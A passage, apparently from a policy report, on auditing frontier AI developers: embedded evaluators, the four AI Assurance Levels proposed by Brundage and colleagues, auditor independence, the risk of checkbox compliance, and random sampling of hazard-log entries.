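That month, Anthropic also pledged to admit *embedded evaluators*, outside assessors who work inside the company, and OpenAI promised to do the same. The value of these pledges depends on what the evaluators are allowed to see. In an October update that Davies and Bearman quote, Anthropic wrote that it would "generally seek" to share details of a model's architecture when they are "highly relevant" to assessing risk. It added that such details are at high risk of leaking by accident. That concern is legitimate, but the wording lets Anthropic decide which details are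 highly relevant.

Evaluators may also see more than they can publish, as happened when Anthropic redacted METR's report on its pace of development.

### Four levels of assurance

An audit can mean reading a PDF or spending months inside a company. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) so that readers know which kind of audit took place.

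| Level | What the auditor relies on | What the audit can establish | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Largely information from the company | Mainly the properties of a particular system | The best of current practice, recommended as a baseline for all frontier developers |
| AAL-2 | More access to private information and less trust in the company's statements | Risks across the company as well | Recommended soon for the most advanced developers |
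| AAL-3 and AAL-4 | Very few unchecked assumptions | At AAL-4, that the company has not deceived the auditor in any important way | Not yet feasible |

Auditors should get more access at higher levels. The private information could include a model's internals, its training process, records of safety decisions, the company's use of computing power and interviews with staff. Brundage and colleagues suggest letting a few auditors read the most sensitive material on site under a strict non-disclosure agreement.

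For the coding agent, an auditor at AAL-1 might read the report on the 30,000 test tasks and repeat a few hundred of them. At AAL-2, the auditor might choose which raw logs to inspect and ask the engineers who approve deletions how long they spend on each. The auditor might then discover that another team uses the agent on the payroll database, a use the company's documents don't mention.

METR's work at Anthropic had some features of AAL-2, because METR used private data and spoke to staff. But it focused on how fast the company was progressing, whereas an AAL-2 audit would consider risks across the whole company.

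Brundage and colleagues also want every conclusion to come with conditions, and to lapse automatically when one of them no longer holds.

An auditor paid by the company it audits has a reason to be lenient. The proposal therefore includes disclosure of financial ties, waiting periods for people who move between developers and auditors, and standard contracts that stop companies from shopping for a lenient auditor. It would also create a body to oversee the auditors, similar to the one that oversees financial auditors in the United States.

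Several of the proposal's authors have an interest too, because they work for organisations that assess AI models, such as METR and Apollo Research, which could gain work if audits became compulsory. The field is also small. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI contributed to this proposal, to SaferAI's framework scores and to the review of DeepMind's safety case. When a few people both write and apply the standards, fewer outsiders are left to find mistakes in them, though this overlap isn't evidence of bias.

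### Do audits reward filled-in forms?

Brundage and colleagues warn that auditing could turn into a "checkbox exercise". Once developers know which fields earn points, they can fill them in without making anything safer. A company could raise its score in *AI Transparency Atlas* by adding a detailed page about badly designed deception tests. Zietsman gives the example of the instruction "review outputs before accepting them", which fills the space for a quality check but doesn't specify what the reviewer should look for or what to do when the output is wrong.

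When a document has a field for required information, readers can at least see if it is empty. Because two standards name the reports required for NHS deployments, researchers could show that few deployments had both. The Nimrod safety case recorded which hazards were open, so Haddon-Cave could count them in the inquiry, and the people who accepted the safety case could have counted them too.

When a field is filled in, readers can also compare it with the next version. SaferAI's researchers point out that an explicit tolerance lets readers see when a company weakens its standards. A company that promises only "sufficient safeguards" can accept more failures without changing the document's wording.

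Whether the objection or the reply is stronger depends on the kind of field. Faking a number, a date or a named person is risky because someone may later check it, while a paragraph on "our approach to deception" carries little risk. Scorers could reduce the problem by giving most of their points for entries specific enough to be proved wrong.

Checks on form are also quick enough to run on every document, whereas the DeepMind review took months for one. Regulators could use these checks to reject documents with obvious gaps, then have an auditor examine a random sample of entries from the rest. Suppose a hazard log has 40 complete entries, and in 10 of them the test report doesn't support the goal. An auditor who picks 8 entries at random and reads their test reports has about a 92 per cent chance of finding at least one of the 10. The company can't prepare by tidying a few entries, because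 it doesn't know which ones the auditor will pick. To find hazards missing from the log, the auditor would still have to draw up a separate list, as DeepMind's reviewers did.
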